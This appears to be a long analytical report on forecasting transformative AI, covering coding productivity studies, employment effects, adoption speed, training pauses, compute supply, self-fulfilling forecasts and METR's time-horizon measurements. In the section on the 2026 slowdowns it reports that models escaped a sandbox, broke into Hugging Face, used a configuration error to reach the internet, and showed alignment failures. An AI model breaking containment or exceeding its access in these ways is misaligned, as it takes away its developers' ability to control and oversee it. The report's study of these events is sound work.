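Programmers save their work in steps that researchers can count. A "commit" is a small set of changes, a "pull request" is a larger one that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and a "release" is a version that users can install.

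*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

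Not all of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Two stricter methods give about 1.15-fold, and one of those results could be due to chance. He and colleagues think the stricter methods attribute too much of the increase to general changes over time, but the company did not assign AI at random, so the data cannot be used to determine whether they are right.

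The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, although this measure would miss faults that appear only later.

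In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to the finished product. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools.

| Measure | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
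| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The increase shrinks at almost every stage and disappears after the release stage. Developers have published more new apps in four app stores, including Apple's and Google's, since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or customers need time to find them.

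They explain the pattern with a model in which people still have to do part of the work, and more code cannot easily replace that part. If X is the amount of code and H is human effort at the next stage, both relative to a starting level of 1, a simple version with equal weights is

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one input substitutes poorly for the other. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. For output to double when code doubles, human effort must also double, or AI must take over the human part.

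Even the effect on commits may overstate the increase in total commits, because Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change, and the least active developers had by far the largest increases. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used another method in *Who is using AI to code?* and found a far smaller effect. They estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but their summary of the dataset they published puts the resulting increase in code contributions at 3.6%.

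### From more output to fewer or different jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, who use payroll records from ADP, which pays millions of American workers. In their August 2026 update, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and other studies have found no overall effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2% up to two years after ChatGPT came out. The Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing unusually fast.

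These findings can all be correct. If young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them is less than half a percent of all employment, which would be hard to see in national figures. Employers may also be hiring fewer people rather than laying people off. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. A drop in hiring would first affect people starting their careers. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

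It is harder to tell whether AI caused the shortfall, because the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly dealt with this in the 2025 version of their study by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits all of a firm's workers equally. It does not remove the effect of a shock that makes firms cut junior office jobs before other jobs, as higher interest rates might. No experiment can settle this, because nobody assigns AI to some labour markets and withholds it from others. The link between AI and jobs is therefore the least well tested in the chain, although it matters most to a minister.

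### From one firm to an economy

An effect of AI in one firm may not hold when all firms use it. A company that uses AI to publish twice as many apps may win customers from its rivals, and a study of that company alone would miss the rivals' loss. If every company does the same, customers still have only so many hours to spend on apps, and Demirer's app-store data suggest that this is roughly what has happened.

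Studies also tend to come from settings that favour AI. The company in He's study gave its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, and the researchers treat their results as closer to an upper limit than an industry average. Even there, AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022. In older projects, which much of the economy resembles, the increase was only 12% and could be due to chance.

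Economists have a standard way to add up such effects when they are small:

gain in productivity ≈ share of work that AI affects × average saving on that work

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of the economy's work and save 14.4% of its cost. Multiplying these figures gives a total gain of about 0.7%. If AI instead affected 40% of the work and saved 30%, the gain would be 12%, or just over 1% a year. Most of the difference comes from the share of work affected, which depends on how far AI spreads. Experiments can measure the saving for some tasks, but the spread of AI has to be forecast separately. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which most people who expect transformative AI have in mind.

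### The argument over how fast AI will spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly its abilities improve. Firms have to find out where a tool is reliable, retrain staff, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and they can do this only as fast as people and institutions learn. Regulators rightly slow adoption further where errors are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline adoption figures. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their argument fits well with the small businesses that use AI without integrating it into their operations, and with the long delay before electric motors raised productivity.

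The best reply is that people had to reorganise factories around electric motors, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Firms take on new employees within weeks without redesigning the company, because new employees read the documents, ask questions and learn the job. If an AI could do the same, customers would need no new buildings or machines, and competitors could start new firms around it instead of waiting for old ones to change. On this view, AI has spread slowly so far mostly because current systems still need people to make up for their weaknesses.

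Evidence from software supports both sides. At He's company, human review became a bottleneck, and within months AI was reviewing most of the code. That is faster than one would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though the company was already keen on AI. But in Demirer's data, releases still rise much less than commits, even with better tools. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types, raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents that write code alongside the programmer raised commits by about 109% but releases by only 20%, a smaller gain in releases for each extra commit. These figures end in December 2025, and newer models may do more of the work between writing code and releasing it.

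The dispute therefore depends on whether AI can take over the last human stages of a job, and nobody can test that on systems that cannot yet do it. Forecasters who side with Narayanan and Kapoor can cite nearly every earlier technology as precedent, while those who disagree have to argue that AI will differ from earlier technologies in a way that has appeared in only a few places so far.

### Predictions stated in advance

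Most of the studies above measured effects that had already happened. In a few cases, people made a prediction about deployment before the result was known.

| Prediction | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in METR's first trial, on time per task with AI | 24% less | 19% more |
| Machine-learning experts, on the same trial | 38% less | 19% more |
| Economics experts, on the same trial | 39% less | 19% more |
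| US firms, on their use of AI by mid-2025 | About 9% | In line with the prediction |
| US firms, on their use of AI by mid-2026 | 22% | 17–20% up to early May, 24.6% by early October |

The experts in METR's trial had detailed information about its design but still got the direction of the effect wrong. The firms predicted their own AI use much more accurately. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of them planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and roughly that share was using it by the end of June. The 22% forecast dates from around the end of 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the range for the months up to May, so the firms reached 22% either about on time or a few months late.

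The firms had an easier task than the experts, because they were predicting their own decisions six months ahead and their individual mistakes could cancel out. The experts were predicting how a tool would affect other people's work. Forecasting transformative AI requires predicting effects of this kind, but much larger and much further ahead.

In the tenth month, the software company reached its target of doubling output, but this is not a good test of prediction because managers and engineers were working towards the target and AI accounts for only part of the increase. A better test will be possible in March 2027. The median worker in METR's survey expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 by then, up from 2 in March 2026. But if METR checks this by asking the same people again, it will learn only how well they predicted their own later opinion.

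## Isolation: whether AI progress can be modelled apart from politics, supply and the forecasts themselves

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted they had been unclear about what the dates from the AI Futures Model meant. Their supplementary notes implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. But they had given this little thought, and some of them had been assuming that no such slowdown would happen. They decided that their future dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which they thought more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

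Their dates are therefore conditional. When Kokotajlo gave November 2027 as his median for the Automated Coder, he meant that it had an even chance of arriving by then if nobody held AI back. The earlier medians may not all have rested on the same assumption, so it is unclear how much of the gap between his dates and Lifland's came from disagreement about AI.

People also need to be able to tell whether the condition holds. Two days after the August post, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, so on a strict reading the condition was already false. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" instead. This wording is more realistic, but it doesn't specify how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

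To predict when a milestone will actually arrive, a forecaster must get the chance of a slowdown from another source, and must also consider shortages of chips and electricity and how people will react to the forecasts. Even the weaker version of Popper's isolation condition requires these influences to be small or of roughly known size and frequency.

### How a possible halt moves a median date

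Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without a halt, a milestone has a 25% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by the end of 2027, 65% by mid-2028 and 75% by the end of 2028. She also thinks governments might halt AI development on January 1, 2027, for either six months or two years. For simplicity, she assumes that a halt stops all progress and that development then resumes as if no time had passed.

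| Halt | Chance of this case | Milestone by end of 2027 | By mid-2028 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Six months | 30% | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| Two years | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 32.5% | 47.5% | 57% |

Her median moves from the end of 2027 to August 2028. It would still be August 2028 if the longer halt lasted ten years instead of two, because a halt of either length would delay the milestone past that date. The later part of her forecast would change a great deal.

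The median depends much more on how likely the longer halt is. If she raises its chance from 20% to 40% and lowers the chance of no halt to 30%, the overall chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 falls to 42%, so her median moves into 2029 even though what she knows about AI hasn't changed.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level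 of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), one kind of training stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned run did not start until August 28.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after the company had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents look for ways out. The length of the pause is unclear because NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, while the Press Trust of India dates it to September 20.

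OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead. In *AI #188*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the decision to shelve Astra to alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 19 (*AI #195*), so customers waited only weeks longer for a new Astra model, whether or not it was based on the shelved one.

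Anthropic slowed down only partially, delaying the pretraining of its next model while continuing smaller-scale research. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed it from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and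 related work and is moving more than 100 others.

Outsiders cannot check how long this delay is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. But in its stock-market filing of October 26, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month. Since a false statement there would carry legal risk, the blogger believes the company did postpone something.

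Delaying a training run can also delay a milestone by much less time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits. Adding six weeks to a forecast date would therefore overstate the effect about fifteenfold.

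Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead to a rival without much changing when somebody first builds a dangerous system.

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if companies kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. Repeated waits have a larger effect than a single late training run because each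 new model starts helping with research later.

Unlike these measures, a long halt would delay transformative AI by years, but people who want AI to slow down disagree about whether to have one. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. But Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. A forecaster has to judge which view, if either, governments will adopt.

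Mowshowitz's forecast also depends on this judgement. If "we do nothing to slow down", he (as thezvi) would be surprised if there were nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. He expects later dates if companies or governments act together.

### Chips and electricity

Forecasts of effective compute assume that companies can get the chips and electricity they are willing to pay for. Epoch AI's figures for 2020–2025 imply that training compute grew about 3.6x a year and that better algorithms contributed another 3x. At those rates, a milestone that needs 100 times today's effective compute would be about two years away if supply kept up.

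| Growth in training compute | Time to reach 100 times today's effective compute |
|---|---|
| 3.6x a year, as in 2020–2025 | 23 months |
| 1.8x a year | 33 months |
| None | 50 months |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic because they assume algorithms keep improving at the same rate, even though researchers need chips to test new ideas.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) calculated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% of the forecast pace. They projected that, at this rate, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in training compute to slow, which would delay the leap further, not counting any speedup from AI's help with research. By August, Halstead expected more spending on AI than he had in December, but the compute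 projections in Lifland and Kokotajlo's model still dated from December. Even forecasters who include supply in their models have to keep updating their assumptions about it.

Electricity supply may limit AI progress. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom, and the figures include data centres that do no AI work.

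Memory chips are another constraint on supply. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already bought everything it would produce in 2026. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a forecaster can learn a good deal about the next two years from orders and construction under way, but much less about the 2030s, when supply will depend on factories that nobody has yet decided to build.

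Export controls are harder to predict because a government can change them suddenly. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. The government allowed the H20 again that summer, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. Someone who predicted China's chip supply in May 2025 assuming that policy would stay the same would have been wrong within three months.

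These controls also affect how American companies and politicians think about slowing down. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. If China gets more chips and the gap narrows, American politicians may be less willing to accept a delay. A forecaster therefore can't treat supply and politics as independent risks and multiply their probabilities.

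### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people can change what they do, unlike a forecast of an eclipse. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper imagined a prediction that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believed it would sell on the third day, so prices would fall early and the prediction would be wrong. *An epistemic free-riding problem?* (2004), a chapter on Popper's philosophy of social science, quotes his view that the influence of social scientists' pronouncements "destroys their objectivity".

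A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how chip companies turned Moore's law into a shared target. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments planned around them. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it did not stay close to the predicted pace.

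Belief in Moore's law helped keep the trend steady, so a forecaster who extrapolated it without considering that influence would have done well for decades. The influence is easy to overlook while everyone shares the belief, but the forecaster would have had no warning if companies had stopped believing that the next step was worth its cost.

Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic AI forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent, though their detailed example comes from chips. It is difficult to show that any particular AI forecast changed investment, because companies that spend heavily on AI also have rivals to worry about and growing revenue, so their spending would probably have risen without the forecast.

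Forecasters have had a more visible role in politics. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. These cases show that politicians and employees take such forecasts seriously, but not that any government has changed its policy because of one.

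Anthropic's waiting period is a clearer case of an expectation changing behaviour. Amodei justifies it by saying that AI may soon be able to build its own successor without human help, which he thinks no company should allow. The pretraining delay shows why timing alone is weak evidence of a forecast's influence. It became public on November 30, less than three weeks after Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and called for a pause. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, so the November forecast cannot have caused it.

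Despite Popper's share-price example, a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this is possible if the forecaster knows how people will react and their reaction changes smoothly with the number she publishes.

Suppose she thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody reacts to her forecast. She also thinks that governments become more likely to stop it as her published probability rises, by five percentage points for every ten. If she publishes 60%, the chance that they stop it is 30%, so the milestone's real chance is only 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. To be right, she has to publish a probability f that already includes the reaction:

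f = p × (1 − kf), which gives f = p / (1 + kp)

Here p is the chance without any reaction (60%) and k is the strength of the reaction (0.5). The answer is about 46%. At that figure, governments have a 23% chance of stopping the milestone, so the chance of reaching it is 0.6 × 0.77, or about 46% again.

The difficulty is finding k. If governments ignore forecasts, k is zero and she should publish 60%. If they react twice as strongly as she assumed, she should publish about 38%. They might instead speed up their own programmes to avoid losing a race, which would make k negative and the right number higher than 60%. Nobody has measured k for AI, and it may change with each new forecast.

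### Putting outside influences into the model

Modellers can reply that they can include these influences. Epoch AI's GATE model already calculates investment instead of assuming it. In August, Lifland and colleagues began simulating the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly to estimate what would happen if a policy reduced the compute available for AI development. Lifland could put numbers on Amodei's proposals within a day because his group had tools for testing policies.

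This is an improvement, but the resulting predictions are still conditional. To estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he considered generous. To turn his estimate into a date, a forecaster also has to judge whether Congress will pass such a law, when it would take effect and whether companies would find ways round it.

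Those judgements hardly matter for a short waiting period. If the rule delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by two months, even someone certain that it will take effect should move their date by only two months, which is far less than the uncertainty in the rest of the forecast. The same judgement about a halt lasting several years can move the median by a year or more, as in the example of the two-year halt. Forecasters therefore need good probabilities mainly for large interruptions, which also have the fewest past cases.

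| Influence | Past cases | What a forecaster can estimate from them |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips and electricity | Decades of production and price records | Growth over the next year or two, within a range |
| Pauses by AI companies | A few in the second half of 2026 | That short pauses happen, but not how often |
| Government halts to research | A few in other sciences | Very roughly, how long one might last |
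| War over Taiwan's chip factories | None | Possible damage, but not its probability |
| Reactions to AI forecasts | No measured cases | Almost nothing |

Even the estimated rate of short pauses depends on when the forecaster starts counting. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's delay all happened between August and November 2026, a rate of about nine a year. But critics had been calling for pauses since at least March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months and none of the leading ones did. Counting the same three cases from that date gives less than one a year. Which start date is better depends on whether the summer of 2026 permanently changed how AI companies behave, and a few months of records are not enough to tell.

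Other sciences offer a little evidence about longer halts. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About seven months later, in February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed rules for resuming most of them. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses such as influenza more dangerous. It lifted the pause more than three years later, in December 2017. Neither halt involved companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake or a rival power that might carry on alone, so a forecaster who applies these lengths to AI is making another untested assumption.

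## Stationarity: whether growth rates and relationships stay the same

Even if nobody halted AI research and chips stayed plentiful, a forecaster would need to know whether AI will keep improving at its recent pace. METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon of the best AI models had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. Either progress was speeding up, or the measurements were too rough to show that it was steady.

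### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
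2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.2 hours.

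A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's measured horizon can fall when its results on short tasks improve. In a March post, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon after changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR had also just corrected a mistake that made all its curves too shallow, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the January table predate this correction.

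The suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of them. METR thinks about 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Once a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still said the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

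### Wrong rates and noisy measurements

If a model has a horizon of h hours and horizons double every D days, the time until they reach H hours is

days = D × log₂(H / h)

Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. The table also shows a working week and a working year.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 88.6 days each | At 130.8 days each | At 196.5 days each | Gap between fastest and slowest |
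|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 117 days | 173 days | 260 days | 143 days |
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 300 days | 443 days | 665 days | 365 days |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 617 days | 911 days | 1,369 days | 752 days |

The formula multiplies any error in D by the number of doublings, so a wrong rate shifts the forecast date more when the target is further away. An error in the starting horizon shifts every date by the same amount. If the true horizon today is 8 hours instead of 16, every date in the middle column is one doubling, or 131 days, later. Choosing the wrong rate shifts the date for the working week by about as much, and the date for the working year by nearly six times as much.

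Noise also makes the rate hard to estimate over short periods. If horizons really double three times a year, but METR overstates the latest one by a factor of two, someone with one year of data sees four doublings instead of three and estimates a doubling time of 91 days instead of 122. With three years of data, they see ten doublings instead of nine and estimate 110 days. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's chart on the same grounds, because its trend is clear over several years but not over shorter periods.

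The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-4's estimated horizon became much shorter and GPT-5's became 55% longer. The new doubling time's confidence interval, 107 to 161 days, excludes the long-run figure of 196.5 days, so random error alone probably does not explain the faster pace since 2023.

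Some of it may come from the unit of measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

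Models crossed much of this easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o1, released in December, had one of about 40. That is three doublings in seven months, or about 70 days each. Beyond the easy stretch, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, or about 113 days per doubling. So the 88.6-day rate may be too fast for long tasks, though 113 days is still well below the long-run figure. The 113-day estimate is also rough, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 minutes, which would mean 182 days per doubling, to 729 minutes, which would mean 76.

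### Changes in how developers make progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which has different weaknesses, also shows a change of pace. Epoch AI calculates it by combining results from many tests, using a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is. Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Extrapolating the earlier pace from that month would have given a forecast about 12 points too low by the end of 2025, which is half the gap between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores. The best public models roughly kept to the new pace, gaining 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, according to Epoch's data.

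One likely cause is that developers began to use compute differently. They had previously used most of their training compute to teach models to predict text. From 2024 they put much more into reinforcement learning and let models use more compute while answering. Epoch estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. GPT-5 nevertheless did better on most tests, so a forecaster who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. The scaling laws for text prediction still held, but they do not cover the better use that OpenAI had found for additional compute.

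A new method can also cause a burst of progress that can't last. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while total training compute grows 3.6x a year. After about 17 months, reinforcement learning would use all the training compute and could then grow no faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January figures, predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of compute. This is the kind of reasoning Popper wanted, because it explains a trend and identifies what would end it. But Anthropic's benchmark results had shown no slowdown by October 2026 and were improving faster than before.

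Estimates of how fast algorithms improve also vary widely. In 2024, Epoch researchers and their colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, better algorithms made training 1.8 to 5.3 times as efficient each year. If training compute grows 3.6x a year, a milestone that needs 100 times today's effective compute is 19 months away at the fast end and 29 at the slow end.

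Algorithmic progress may depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments and literature review explained less than a 100-fold gain. Larger experiments suggested that most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over an older design grows with the amount of compute. If companies stopped adding compute, gains of this kind would stop growing too. Forecasters therefore can't assume that algorithms would keep improving as before if compute growth halved.

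### When AI speeds up AI research

AI may also change the pace of its own development. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's study of Anthropic, which found progress about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speedup on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

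That interval does not cover every source of error. The Argentine press report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) describes METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent 29 points would be 1.45 times the normal pace, not 1.9 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves on some points.

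Even if the 29 points are exactly right, they fit several patterns of future progress. Claude Mythos Preview might have been a single jump, after which the old pace resumes. Anthropic might have moved to a new, steady pace. Or AI might be speeding up research more each year, so that the pace keeps doubling.

| Rule | Year to October 2026 | Next year | Year after | Gain over the two future years |
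|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump, then the old pace | 29 points | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| New steady pace | 29 points | 29 | 29 | 58 |
| Pace doubles every year | 29 points | 58 | 116 | 174 |

The data are already evidence against a single jump. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could believe there was one, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October 2026, and including them raised the estimated increase from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

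Telling the other two rules apart will take longer. If METR repeats its study in October 2027 with about the same precision, it could probably tell whether the pace has doubled again or stayed the same. But if the pace is doubling, forecasters would learn this only after much of the change they wanted to predict had happened. By then, Anthropic's models would have gained another 58 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

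Forecasts based on Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also depend on the choice of curve. The company reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If we take the February figure as 1%, the share would reach 90% in autumn 2026 at a constant growth rate, in early 2027 on an S-shaped curve, or in late 2027 on a straight line.

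Naam thinks that forecasters are extrapolating the wrong measurements. Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark, so they favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones that researchers usually work on. He finds that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on tests, and that the gap is growing. If AI's horizon on real work were always a tenth of its horizon on tests, a forecaster could divide by ten and keep METR's doubling time. Because the gap is growing, the growth rate measured on tests doesn't apply to real work either.

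If AI stays much worse at messy work, it will speed up research less than the benchmark results imply. Staff reports do not settle how large the speedup will be. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model in October as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because making individual employees more productive does not make the company more productive by the same factor.

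### The Lucas critique

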